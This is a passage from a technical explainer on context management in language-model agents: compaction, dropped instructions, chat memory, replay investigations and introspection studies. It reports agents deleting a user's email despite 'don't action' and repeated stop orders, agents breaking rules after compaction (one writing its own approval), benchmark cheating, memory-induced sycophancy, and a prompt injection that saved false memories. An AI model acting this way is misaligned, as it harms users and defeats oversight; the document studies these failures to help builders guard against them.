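*Context Engineering* reports that Anthropic's research system, which uses sub-agents, did 90.2% better than a single agent. That figure compares two whole systems, so we can't tell from it how much of the gain came from separate contexts.

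### Do summaries work better than simpler methods?

Lindenbauer and colleagues compared hiding old tool results with summarising on 500 software repair tasks. One version of the agent hid all results more than ten steps old. Another summarised 21 steps at a time and kept the last ten in full. The table gives the share of tasks solved and the average cost per task:

| Model | No management | Old results hidden | Summarised |
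|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0%, $1.12 | 15.0%, $0.55 | 16.0%, $0.50 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning | 23.0%, $0.51 | 24.6%, $0.46 | 24.8%, $0.51 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4%, $1.29 | 54.8%, $0.61 | 53.8%, $0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8%, $0.41 | 35.6%, $0.18 | 36.0%, $0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning | 40.4%, $0.56 | 36.4%, $0.24 | 31.4%, $0.25 |

In four of the five set-ups, hiding old results and summarising each cut the cost by 41% to 57%. Most of the differences in tasks solved are within the margin of error, about four points either way. Hiding old results was therefore about as good as summarising, and it is much simpler. Combining the two cost 7% less than hiding alone.

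In the last row of the table, both methods solved significantly fewer tasks than the unmanaged agent, with summarising nine points lower. This result doesn't support Lindenbauer and colleagues' conclusion that any of these methods is better than none. A builder who cares more about results than cost should also test the unmanaged version if the task fits in the window.

Anthropic's *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform* reported larger benefits in September 2025. On the company's internal search tasks, clearing old tool results improved performance by 29%, and adding a notes tool raised the gain to 39%. In a separate 100-turn web search test, clearing reduced token use by 84% and let agents finish tasks on which they would otherwise have run out of space. Anthropic doesn't give the underlying scores. If many runs without either feature also ran out of space in the first test,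 much of the gain may come from agents being able to finish.

The most relevant results for current agents come from *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026), which tested compaction on tasks that take hours, such as reproducing a research paper in code. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did about equally well whether the harness compacted at 160,000 tokens or 380,000. The older GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.38 on reproducing papers at the lowest threshold and about 0.60 at 260,000 tokens and above.

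No method reliably beat an ordinary summary written by the model doing the task. Some did worse, but only with certain models:

- When Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, wrote the summaries, GPT-5.4 fell from 0.59 to 0.43 on the research papers. Opus 4.6 was unaffected.
- Removing the model's reasoning before summarising caused the same fall in GPT-5.4, and again did not affect Opus 4.6.
- Saving the full history to a file and telling the agent where to find it did not help any model, and GPT-5.3-Codex fell from 0.38 to about 0.24.

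These scores come from three papers with two runs each, so small differences mean little. The last result is still surprising, since the file kept all the information. One likely reason is that an agent searches the file only when something in its context suggests that information is missing.

### What summaries leave out

An agent can maintain its benchmark score after a compaction but lose some of its instructions. In one of the benchmarks that Salle and colleagues used, the agent has to rebuild a program from its documentation and a copy it can run but not read. The first message contains three rules: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. Although the models were explicitly prompted to include constraints that should persist, the first summary left out about one of the three rules on average, and the tenth left out about two. The average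 number of rules missing per summary was 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex, 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 0.51 for Opus 4.6.

Agents began to cheat before the first compaction, so the loss of the rules does not explain when they started. An agent that is already breaking a rule may be less likely to include that rule in its summary.

Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions, in which users had given 269 instructions before a compaction. The next summaries kept 81% of them. They lost only 6% of the instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. This makes sense, because the half-built program contains evidence of what the user wants built, but its files contain no record of an instruction such as not to touch the payment code.

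If each compaction loses 37% of such prohibitions, about 16% (0.63⁴) would survive the four compactions of a 300-step task. The true figure may be higher, since a rule that appears in one summary is probably more likely to appear in the next.

Wang and colleagues found much heavier losses, with summaries keeping only 17% of instructions on average. They mostly used small open models, which reduced 100,000 tokens to a few hundred, and built many of the long conversations by joining separate ones on similar topics. GPT-5.4-mini kept between 7% and 98% of instructions, depending on the type of conversation. The figures from real sessions are a better guide for a builder using a leading model.

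*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested whether an agent behaves differently when compaction drops a rule from its context. Seven models first received a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, and later a request that would require breaking it. The models never broke the rule when they had the full history, but broke it 30% of the time after compaction. For 81 of the compacted cases, Chen had other models judge whether the summary still contained the rule. The agent broke the rule in 40% of the cases where the summary had dropped it, and in none where the summary had kept it.

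The quality of the summary mattered more than the agent reading it. GLM-5.1 broke rules 7% of the time when it worked from its own summaries and 53% of the time when it worked from DeepSeek's. Chen deliberately kept the summaries very short, so the 30% violation rate is probably higher than most products would see. When the length limit rose from 15 words to 300, the rate fell from 28% to 7%.

### Readable and encrypted summaries

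Bolin explains that users of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, used to type a command to have the model write a readable summary, which Codex then used as the new start of the conversation. Codex now compacts the conversation automatically, through a service that returns a list of items to replace the old history. The list includes an encrypted compaction item, which OpenAI describes as "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable".

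A builder can check a readable summary for a missing rule, correct a mistake, delete a password or give the summary to another company's model. The builder can't do any of this with the encrypted item, and researchers can't evaluate the item by reading it, as Wang and colleagues did with summaries. The returned list can also include some of the original messages, so the builder can at least check whether the message containing the rule is among them.

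Encryption may have an advantage, because it lets OpenAI carry forward reasoning that it doesn't show to users. GPT-5.4 scored lower when the summariser had no access to its reasoning, which suggests that carrying it forward could matter. But Bolin says only that the item preserves the model's "latent understanding" of the conversation, so it's unclear whether the item contains text or some other form of data. Either way, it is part of the next call's input, so the model is still stateless.

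Builders also need to check what else compaction keeps. According to OpenAI, automatic compaction keeps tools that the builder added during the conversation, but manual compaction does not. After manual compaction, the harness has to supply those tools again.

### Summer Yue's inbox

The best-known case of an instruction reportedly lost in compaction happened in February 2026 to Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab. Yue had been using OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, to sort email, and it had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox. Yue then asked it to go through a real inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to".

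Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's posts and describes a screenshot of the conversation. The agent ran a series of commands, one with a comment about a plan to "trash EVERYTHING in inbox older than Feb 15" that wasn't on its list of emails to keep. At 6:00 pm, Yue asked what was going on, and over the next three minutes wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept issuing commands, including one labelled "Keep looping until we clear everything old".

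Yue could not stop the agent by phone, so she ran to the Mac mini it was running on. She stopped it by killing all the processes on the computer, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. The article says the agent deleted hundreds of emails, but the posts it quotes give no number.

Yue said the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which lost the original instruction. The screenshot supports Yue's account of the commands and the ignored messages. But neither the compaction summary nor the model's next input is public, so outsiders can't confirm why the agent began deleting. Another possible cause is a "be proactive" instruction left in the agent's files. Yue had removed all the ones that turned up before the incident, but later wrote, "Maybe I missed something".

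Losing the first instruction also doesn't explain why the agent ignored the later ones, which Yue sent while it was already deleting. The harness may have held new messages until the agent finished its turn, as the simple agent loop shown earlier would, in which case the model never received the order to stop.

Afterwards, the agent apologised for breaking Yue's instruction and wrote that it had saved a rule to get explicit approval before acting. The apology is poor evidence of what went wrong, because a model can write a plausible apology whatever the cause.

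Wang and colleagues based an experiment on the incident. They gave gpt-oss-120b an inbox of 460 emails and nearly the same instruction, and compacted the history once it passed 100,000 tokens. They made 20 summaries and continued from each one five times, with messages such as "Keep going" that never approved a deletion. The agent never deleted email before compaction, but it did so afterwards in 30 of 100 sessions.

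In 25 of the sessions, the agent worked from a summary that still included the instruction, and it deleted email in 2 of them (8%). It deleted email in 28 of the 75 sessions without the instruction (37%). These results make Yue's diagnosis quite plausible, although the experiment used one open model and can't show what happened on Yue's computer.

### Keeping a rule in force

The safest assumption is that any rule found only in the conversation will eventually disappear. After every compaction, the harness should put the user's standing rules back into the context, preferably in the user's own words. In Chen's tests, this took about 47 tokens and brought violations back to zero. Rules in a system message that the harness never summarised were equally safe.

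To identify lasting instructions, Wang and colleagues had a small model read each user message and add any it found to a separate list. The harness attached this list to every summary. The list kept over 90% of the instructions. In multiple-choice tests, models given the list with the summary chose the reply that followed the instruction at least 93% of the time, up from about 54% with the summary alone.

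Repeating a rule doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it. In the inbox experiment, restating the instruction once after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. In one of the remaining failures, the agent wrote its own statement of approval and deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the delete tool at the same time. Chen's result may have been better because the test was easier, with each agent making only one decision after compaction.

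Builders should also test their summaries by questioning the model. They can copy a compacted conversation into a separate branch, so that the questions don't affect the real task, and ask about details from the full history. The questions should cover exact figures, failed attempts and especially prohibitions, since summaries lose those most often. This is the only way to test an encrypted item. It can reveal a missing rule, but the model may still break a rule it recites correctly, and builders will miss any loss they don't think to ask about.

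When a mistake would be hard to undo, the harness itself should enforce the rule, for example by holding each deletion until the user approves it. The delete tool in Wang and colleagues' experiment had no approval step. With one, the agent could still have tried to delete email in those 43 sessions, but the harness would have deleted nothing without the user's consent.

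## Carrying memory from one conversation to the next

A chatbot can "remember" a user from last week because a program saved some text from the earlier conversation and put part of it into the new context, without changing the model's weights.

### How a remark becomes a memory

Suppose Priya writes in March, "I'm vegetarian. What can I cook with lentils?" A typical memory system then works like this:

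| Step | What the program does | In Priya's case |
|---|---|---|
| Write | Has a model pick out facts worth keeping | "User is vegetarian" |
| Store | Saves the note outside the model, often with a date | An entry in a database |
| Select | Looks for notes that fit a new message | Priya asks about dinner, and the note matches |
| Insert | Adds the chosen notes to the context | The model reads the note before Priya's question |
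| Update | Changes or replaces a note when the facts change | Priya starts eating fish |
| Delete | Removes a note | Priya asks the chatbot to forget her diet |

Some systems skip the selection and insert one short summary into every chat. Others search by meaning. A small model turns each note and each new message into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the program ranks the notes by how closely their lists point in the same direction as the message's:

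similarity = (q · m) / (|q| |m|)

If the message is q = (0.8, 0.6), a note at (1, 0) scores 0.8 and a note at (0, 1) scores 0.6, so the note at (1, 0) goes in first. *Beyond the Context Window* (Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit, 2026) tested a system in which each list has 1,536 numbers and the program inserts the 20 closest notes. Those notes came to about 1,000 tokens per question, from histories of about 100,000 tokens.

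Because these memories are text, users can move them from one company's chatbot to another's. Google's *Make the switch* describes a prompt that users paste into their old chatbot, which replies with a summary of their preferences. They then paste the summary into Gemini. Claude can import memories too, though Anthropic warns that Claude may not keep personal details unrelated to work.

### ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini

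OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* describes an older version of the feature that keeps a list of separate memories and a newer one that continually updates a broader summary. ChatGPT can also use past chats, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail, but it searches them only when that is likely to improve the reply. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* recommends saved memories for anything the user always wants ChatGPT to keep in mind, because ChatGPT doesn't retain every detail of past chats.

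Claude saves separate topics while the user chats, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. On paid plans it can also search old conversations, and each search appears in the chat as a tool call. By default Claude doesn't save sensitive topics such as health or religion, and it never saves government ID numbers or immigration status, even if the user asks. Anthropic writes that memory transforms Claude from "a stateless chat interface" into a collaborator. That fairly describes the product, but the model still depends on the text the product supplies.

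Gemini generates "personalised insights" from past chats (Google, *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, 2026) and separately keeps instructions users ask it to save, such as "Always give me vegetarian recipes" (Google, *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*). In November 2026, Google began rolling out a memory summary that sorts personal details into categories and shows a history of changes. It is officially for adult subscribers in the US, but Keverenge found it working on a free account outside the US (*Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary to let you see and edit*, 2026).

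### What users can inspect and erase

| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user can read | A summary or a list of memories; sources under some replies | A list of topics; citations to old chats | A memory summary, where available |
| What the user can change | Correct, delete or ask ChatGPT not to mention something | Edit or delete a topic; pause or reset all memory | Add, edit or delete details |
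| What happens to the memory if the user deletes a chat | A saved memory made from it can remain | Memories made from it remain | Gemini stops using that chat to personalise replies |

To erase a fact, a user usually has to find every copy of it. OpenAI tells users to delete the saved memory and the chat where they first mentioned the information, then check files and connected apps. Its "Don't mention this again" option leaves the source in place. OpenAI may also keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days. If Gemini learned something from a connected app, Google tells users to disconnect the app and delete the chats that contain the information, because Gemini could find it again if either source remained.

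None of these views is the same as the model's input. ChatGPT's summary can omit details, and the sources under a reply may not include everything that shaped it. If Priya finds nothing about her diet in the summary, ChatGPT may still have information about it.

People other than the user can also add to a chatbot's memory. In 2024, the security researcher Johann Rehberger hid instructions in material that ChatGPT processed and got it to save false memories, including that Rehberger was 102 years old. A prompt injection that is saved to memory can affect all later conversations, instead of the single conversation it would normally affect.

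### Instruction files for coding agents

Coding agents use a simpler kind of memory. Codex looks for files named AGENTS.md, and Anthropic's Claude Code looks for files named CLAUDE.md. These files contain standing instructions, such as how to run the tests or which folders to leave alone. At the start of a session, the harness reads the files and puts their text into the model's first input. This text is the "user instructions" in Bolin's account of Codex.

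The whole main file goes into the context, so no rule in it depends on retrieval. People can read it, correct it and share it with their team, like any other file in the project. The previous section described notes that an agent writes during a task. These become the same kind of memory if a later session loads them.

But every line in such a file takes up context in every session, whether it helps or not. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) found that files written by a model slightly lowered agents' success rates on average, files written by developers slightly raised them, and both kinds raised costs. A builder should probably keep the file short and limit it to things the agent can't easily learn from the code.

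### A wrong answer from an old note

In September, while planning a trip, Priya mentions that she eats fish again. The memory program doesn't save the remark. In November she starts a new chat, and the model receives this:

```
system:  You are a helpful assistant.
         Saved notes: User is vegetarian.
user:    I'm at a seafood restaurant. What should I order?
```

The model replies, "Since you're vegetarian, ask for the vegetable risotto." This reply is wrong for Priya, although it is sensible given the input.

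Other faults could have produced the same reply. To tell them apart, a builder should look first at the input to the call and then at the stored notes:

| Is the current fact in the input? | What is in the store? | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | The current fact | The model ignored it, or followed an older note beside it |
| No | The current fact | The program didn't retrieve it |
| No | Only an earlier version | The memory is out of date |
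| No | Nothing on the subject | The program never wrote it |

Priya's note is out of date. A better search would not have helped, because the store contained nothing about fish. The builder can confirm this by adding "User eats fish" to the input by hand and asking again. If the model now recommends a fish dish, it can use the fact when the input includes it.

A remembered fact has to get through each stage:

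P(fact used) = P(written) × P(retrieved | written) × P(used | retrieved)

With chances of 90%, 80% and 90%, the model uses the fact 65% of the time. Perfect retrieval would raise this only to 81%.

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a version of this test on six memory systems in *Do Conversational Agents Need Explicit Memory?*. Their benchmark marks which messages support each answer, so they could skip the search and give the model the notes made from exactly those messages. With two systems, MemoryBank and A-Mem, the model then answered nearly as well from the notes as from the original messages. The best scores for these two systems were 21 to 22 points lower with an ordinary search, so much of the loss came from retrieval. With the other four, the model scored well below its results from the original messages even when given the right notes, so those systems had lost information when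 writing the notes.

### Selected notes or the full history?

Zhou and colleagues used LongMemEval, as did Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit. It is a set of 500 questions, each with a history of many conversations totaling roughly 100,000 tokens. Some questions ask about facts that changed during those conversations, and some ask about things the user never mentioned, for which the right answer is to say so.

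| Answering model | Full history | Notes from a memory system | Search of the original messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 82.4% | 49.0% | Not tested |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 48.2% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Qwen3-30B | 22.2% | 46.4–64.0%, for six systems | 62.8–78.0% |

The first two rows come from Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit and the last from Zhou and colleagues. The two teams used different models to grade the answers, so small differences between their results mean little. But the full history was the best choice for one model and by far the worst for another, which fits the earlier evidence that models vary widely in how well they use a long context. Leading models of late 2026 are much stronger than any of these, which probably favours the full history when it fits in the context window.

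Searching the original messages did better than the best memory system, without any note-writing. With a weaker embedding model, however, the search that reached 78.0% scored only 63.2%, slightly below the best memory system. A memory system can therefore look good just because its makers compared it with a poor search. Writing the notes also took from about 6 minutes per history for the fastest system to over three and a half hours for A-Mem.

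The best memory system did beat the best message search on questions whose answer wasn't in the history, by 7 points on LongMemEval and 15 points on a second benchmark.

Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit also report results on a test of users' personal details, where the memory system scored 62.5% and GPT-5-mini with the full history scored 69.8%. They say the memory system did "just as well", which is generous. It beat only GPT-OSS-120B, a different model from the one that read the notes.

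They estimate that notes become cheaper than resending the full history after about ten questions about a history of 100,000 tokens. This assumes that the provider charges a tenth of the normal price for the cached history from the second question on. If the user returns a week later, the cache will have expired. In their tests, an uncached question with the full history cost about $0.029. Writing the notes cost about $0.044 once, and each question using them cost $0.0013. Without a cache, notes would therefore be cheaper overall from the second question.

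Choosing between the full history and a memory system is easier when the history is short. *Ground Truth First* (2026), a test that follows simulated users over time, found that giving the model the full history matched or beat the best memory system early on. After nine weeks, which one did better depended on which model graded the answers, but the memory system read about half as many tokens per question.

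A builder could start by sending the model the whole message history, then switch to searching the original messages once the history gets too long or expensive to send. Short notes are still useful for facts that should affect every chat, such as an allergy, because a search based on a question about restaurants may not find the message that mentions the allergy.

### When the newer fact is there too

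The model might use the old note even when Priya's remark about fish is in the context. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?*, began by looking for this problem on LongMemEval questions where the model received all the evidence it needed. DeepSeek-V4-Flash still got 36 of 306 wrong. In 16 of those, AI graders from two model families agreed that it had used an outdated or incomplete version of the facts. Human graders tended to blame this cause less, so 16 is probably an upper limit.

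They then built StateMemBench, with 234 scenarios about research, shopping and personal finance. Facts change over many sessions, and the answer to a final question depends on the current ones. For each question, the researchers worked out in advance the answer that the old fact would lead to, so they can tell this mistake from others. Some scenarios test the opposite error, in which the model discards a decision that still holds.

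With the whole conversation in its context, DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave the current answer only 14.9% of the time. The longest conversations were about 15,000 tokens, so lack of space can't explain the failures. The strongest existing method reached 20.5%. The researchers' system, StateMem, reached 36.3% by recording which notes depend on which others. If Priya's shopping list depends on the note "User is vegetarian", StateMem marks the list for rechecking when her diet changes.

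The researchers designed these scenarios to mislead models, so the scores aren't failure rates for ordinary use. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, searching the original messages gave up to 88.9% correct answers on LongMemEval's questions about changed facts. Models can often handle simple updates, but they have much more trouble when other facts depend on the one that changed or when the old value appears more often.

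### Memories that make a model more agreeable

An accurate note can also make an answer worse. If a chatbot has saved that Priya distrusts a certain medicine, it may describe the evidence in a way that favours her view. *PersistBench* (2026) calls this memory-induced sycophancy, meaning that a stored belief or trait pushes the model towards agreeing with the user when it should answer neutrally.

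*Recalling Too Well* (2026) tested the effect of stored memories with simulated users who had expressed right or wrong beliefs in earlier chats. Stored mistakes led models to adopt the user's error, but much less often when the user had admitted the mistake in the earlier chat. When the stored belief was correct, models that had first answered wrongly switched to the right answer on 72–87% of moral questions and 38–43% of science questions. So what the notes contain seems to influence the models' answers whether or not it is true.

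*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found that memory profiles were associated with more agreement in several models, but not in Llama 4 Scout, perhaps because it was bad at building the profiles. A model may even agree about memories it doesn't have, and *OP-Bench* (2026) tests for this with questions that presuppose a false memory.

Builders can reduce the risk by saving "User said that the medicine is unsafe" instead of "The medicine is unsafe", and by leaving opinions out of the context when the question is factual. Users can ask an important question in a chat with memory turned off and compare the answers.

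### Changing the weights during use

Instead of saving text, a company can train the model on what it has processed. OpenAI may use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models, unless the user turns this off. This process is slow, changes a later model for everyone, and isn't meant to store details about one person, such as their diet. Cursor, which makes a code editor, updates its model much faster. In September 2025 it described training its autocomplete model on whether programmers accepted its suggestions, and releasing new versions throughout the day.

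Training a model on a few new facts tends to damage what it learned earlier. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on new facts and then retested it on older questions. Its score fell by 89% after ordinary fine-tuning and by 71% with LoRA, which uses fewer resources because it trains only a small set of added weights. When they changed only the few memory entries most specific to the new facts, the score fell by 11%.

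In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) had a model write notes about a passage, then trained it on them. It then correctly answered 47.0% of questions about the passage without the passage in its prompt, compared with 33.5% after training on the passage alone. It still forgot earlier passages as it learned new ones.

Test-time training changes some of the weights while the model reads:

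Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ − η∇ℓ(Wₜ₋₁; xₜ)

Here ℓ measures how badly the current weights predict the text xₜ, and η sets the size of each change. For example, if a single weight starts at 0 and should be 3, with ℓ = (W − 3)² and η = 0.25, the first step moves it to 1.5 and the second to 2.25. The weight now carries information about the text, much as the state of a recurrent model does.

*End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) applied this to models of up to 3 billion parameters. At 128,000 tokens, the method predicted text about as well as full attention and ran 2.7 times as fast. But it was far worse at finding a specific detail hidden in the text, so it would be a poor replacement for a note about an allergy. Google researchers also introduced a design called Hope in 2025, which updates different parts of the network at different speeds so that some retain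 information for longer. They too tested it only on small models.

The products still rely on text for personal memory. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google describe saved notes, summaries and searches of past chats, and none of them mentions separate weights for each user.

### When "stateless" stops being true

A model stops being stateless when one conversation changes the weights and a later call uses the changed weights:

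Wₜ₊₁ = g(Wₜ, conversationₜ)

| System | What reaches the next conversation | Is the model stateless? |
|---|---|---|
| Saved notes or an instruction file | Text in the input | Yes |
| Test-time training that resets after each text | Nothing | Yes, because the original weights and the input determine the temporary ones |
| Occasional training on many users' chats | Changes to the shared weights | Only between updates |
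| Weights that keep changing after each conversation | Changes to the weights | No |

In the last case, the same input could get a different reply on Tuesday because of a conversation on Monday, even if the program sent none of Monday's text. To reproduce a reply, the builder would need a copy of the weights from that moment as well as the saved transcript.

Correcting a mistake would also be harder if the fact were in the weights. Priya can open the note "User is vegetarian" and delete it. To remove the fact from the weights, the developer could restore a copy of the model from before the March conversation, but that would also remove everything the model had learned since.

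## Finding out why a system said or did something

If a model is stateless, an investigator who has the exact input to a call can run that call again. Every run starts from the same point because the model retains nothing from earlier runs, unlike a person, who would remember being questioned before.

### Replaying one decision

Suppose the shop's chatbot can now cancel orders, and its instructions tell it to ask the customer for confirmation first. One day it cancels order 1042 without asking. The conversation was long, and the harness had replaced the first part with a summary, which the investigator suspects is to blame. The test has four steps:

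1. **Save the full request.** This means the input after the harness has built it, with the system message, tool definitions, inserted memories, summary, messages, tool results and any reasoning blocks. The investigator also needs the exact model version and settings such as temperature and reasoning effort. The conversation on the customer's screen leaves out most of this.
2. **Send it many times without changes,** and count how often the chatbot skips the confirmation. The harness should record the tool calls without running them, or each replay could cancel an order.
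3. **Remove or change one item,** and send the edited request the same number of times.
4. **Compare the two counts.**

It is best to alternate between the two versions, so that any change on the provider's side affects both.

*Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) uses this design to find out whether an agent failed because of what its harness put in the context.

In the example, the investigator gets these results:

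| Input | Skipped the confirmation | Asked first |
|---|---|---|
| With the summary | 12 | 8 |
| Without the summary | 3 | 17 |

Fisher's exact test gives the chance of a difference this large if the summary had no effect. In that case, the 15 skips would be divided between the two groups of 20 purely by chance, and the probability that k of them fall in the first group is:

P(k) = C(20, k) · C(20, 15 − k) / C(40, 15)

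C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For k = 12, the probability is about 0.0036. Adding the probabilities of the more uneven splits, and of the equally uneven ones in the other direction, gives p ≈ 0.008.

This is good evidence that the summary makes the chatbot more likely to skip the confirmation at this point in this conversation. The size of the effect is much less certain, because the difference of 45 percentage points has a 95% interval of roughly 15 to 66.

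The result doesn't show which part of the summary matters. The summary may contain the sentence "Customer has agreed to cancel order 1042" when the customer had only asked whether that was possible. The investigator can test whether this error matters by correcting only that sentence, which also rules out the summary's length as the cause.

The test also doesn't prove that the summary caused the original cancellation, because the chatbot sometimes skipped the confirmation without the summary. If the true skip rates are 60% with the summary and 15% without it, at least three quarters of the skips with the summary would not have happened without it, but nobody can tell whether the original skip was one of them. The result may not apply to other conversations either.

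An investigator who tests many items will find some differences by chance. If ten items have no effect and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 40%, so a promising result is worth checking with a second set of replays. Twenty replays are too few for small effects or rare behaviour. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 40%, the investigator needs about 100 replays of each version. A behaviour that never appears in 20 replays could still occur in up to about 14% of calls.

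### Following the effect through a longer run

Sometimes the harmful action comes many steps after the mistake that led to it. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, points out that the step that carries out a harmful action is usually not the step that decided on it. Shah's program changes one step of a run, lets the agent continue from there, and compares how often the final outcomes occur. The survey *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) writes the effect of an event e as:

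ΔU(e) = U(τ) − U(τ without e)

Here τ is the whole run and U measures how well it turned out. For example, *Bridge Evidence* (2026) deletes one of ten documents from an agent's search results and replays the run from that step, leaving everything before that point unchanged.

These longer replays are harder to interpret because small changes quickly lead to different runs. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) removed a web-browsing agent's chosen action from its list of options. One step later, the agent chose the same action in the original and altered runs only 28% of the time. The change can still cause a real difference in the final outcome, but it takes many runs to distinguish that from chance. Testing a single decision takes less computation and is usually the better place to start.

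Removing one item at a time also misses causes when each is enough to produce the effect alone. Suppose a saved note repeats the summary's claim that the customer agreed. Removing either one leaves the other, so the rate might stay at 60%, and neither would seem to matter. Shah's program can divide the effect between such items using Shapley values, which average the effect of adding an item over every order in which the items could be added. If either text alone raises the rate from 15% to 60%, the first one added contributes 45 points and the other contributes none, so each has a Shapley value of 22.5 points.

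### What limits replay

| Obstacle | Why it matters | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden system messages | The provider may add instructions or the current date to the input | Replay both versions on the same day |
| Encrypted items | The investigator can't read or edit them | Test the effect of removing the whole item |
| Model updates | The provider may change or retire the model | Record the exact version and replay soon |
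| Changed tools | The order is already cancelled, so a new lookup gives a different result | Reuse saved results and simulate any new ones |
| Random variation | The same input can lead to different replies | Repeat both versions many times |

Encrypted reasoning also complicates the comparison, because some providers reject a request or drop reasoning blocks if the program has edited the text before them. If the investigator deletes the summary and the provider then drops the reasoning after it, the two versions differ in both the summary and the reasoning. The investigator can instead remove that reasoning from both versions, then check that the chatbot still skips the confirmation about as often as before.

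Builders who run an open-weight model have fewer of these problems, because they can keep the weights, the template and the software.

### Why replies vary at temperature zero

Repeated runs are still needed at temperature zero because, as the first section noted, replies can still vary. In September 2025, Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traced most of this variation to how servers group requests into batches.

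Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, (1,000 + 4) + 4 gives 1,000, while 1,000 + (4 + 4) gives 1,010. The order changes with the number of requests the server processes together in a batch, which depends on how many other people are using it. People commonly attributed differing results to parallel calculations on a graphics chip finishing in an unpredictable order, but repeating the same matrix multiplication on the same chip gives exactly the same result every time, and so does processing the same batch of requests.

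An AI lab sampled 1,000 replies from Qwen3-235B at temperature zero, all to the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman". It got 80 different replies, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. From the next token, 992 replies said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and 8 said "New York City".

The researchers then rewrote the calculations so that the order of additions did not depend on the batch size, and all 1,000 replies were identical. This made the server slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 short replies took 42 seconds instead of 26.

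An investigator therefore can't rely on a single replay before and after a change, even at temperature zero. Temperature zero can also hide an effect. If the summary raises the probability of skipping the confirmation from 55% to 95%, skipping is the most probable choice in both versions, so the chatbot will do it nearly every time. Replays should use the settings of the original call.

### Asking the model why

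Asking the chatbot "Why did you cancel my order without checking?" is much quicker, but the question starts another call, in which the model reads the transcript and writes a plausible answer. Anyone else reading the transcript might give the same explanation. If the program has dropped the reasoning behind the decision, as happened with o3, the model has even less information to work from.

Reading a transcript is also an unreliable way to find a cause. According to Shah, the best AI judges identify the step that caused an agent's failure only about 14% of the time on the Who&When benchmark.

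However, the model may have one advantage over anyone else reading the transcript. When a later call contains the same text, the model recomputes the internal activity behind it, as with the rhyme plans described earlier, and its answer can draw on that activity.

### Can models report on their own internal activity?

The Anthropic researcher Jack Lindsey tested whether models use this activity in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025). In one experiment, he asked Claude models what word came to mind when they read a sentence, but prefilled the reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread". He then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The models usually said it was an accident.

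Lindsey next added a pattern of activity that represents "bread" to the model's processing of the original sentence. The text stayed the same, but the model now accepted the word as its own more often. The matching pattern reduced denials more than a control pattern for some other word did. Adding the matching pattern after the prefilled reply had no similar effect. So the model was partly judging whether it had meant the word by checking its earlier internal activity, not just by reading the transcript. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the largest effect in a test of 50 pairs of sentences and words.

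Such a report can also be wrong. In the same experiment, the model had never chosen "bread", but its report included a claim that it had and a made-up reason why the word had come to mind.

In another experiment, Lindsey told the model that he might inject a "thought" into its activity and asked whether it detected one. To pass, the model had to say yes, name the concept, and notice the injection before it mentioned the word. Opus 4.1 passed about 20% of the time at the best setting, and the commercial Claude models reported no injected thoughts in 100 trials without an injection. In one failed trial, the researchers injected "ocean" and the model denied detecting anything, then added that the ocean "remains calm and undisturbed".

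Lindsey calls the ability "highly unreliable and context-dependent". The experiments used few prompts, and injected activity never occurs in normal use. The injected patterns may also carry meanings besides the intended word. Even in successful trials, Lindsey verified only that the model detected the injection and named the concept, so the rest of the model's description could be invented.

### What later studies found

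Research in 2026 has confirmed that some models can detect injected activity, but the ability now looks narrower. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) tested open-weight models. In one setting, Gemma 3 27B detected 10.8% of injections with no false alarms. When the researchers suppressed the activity associated with refusing requests, detection rose to 63.8% and false alarms to 7.3%. The base model reported an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one, so the ability seems to come from later training.

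Models can detect that something is unusual more easily than they can identify it. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that large open models could notice that a concept had been injected but could not reliably name it, and tended to make up common, concrete concepts instead.

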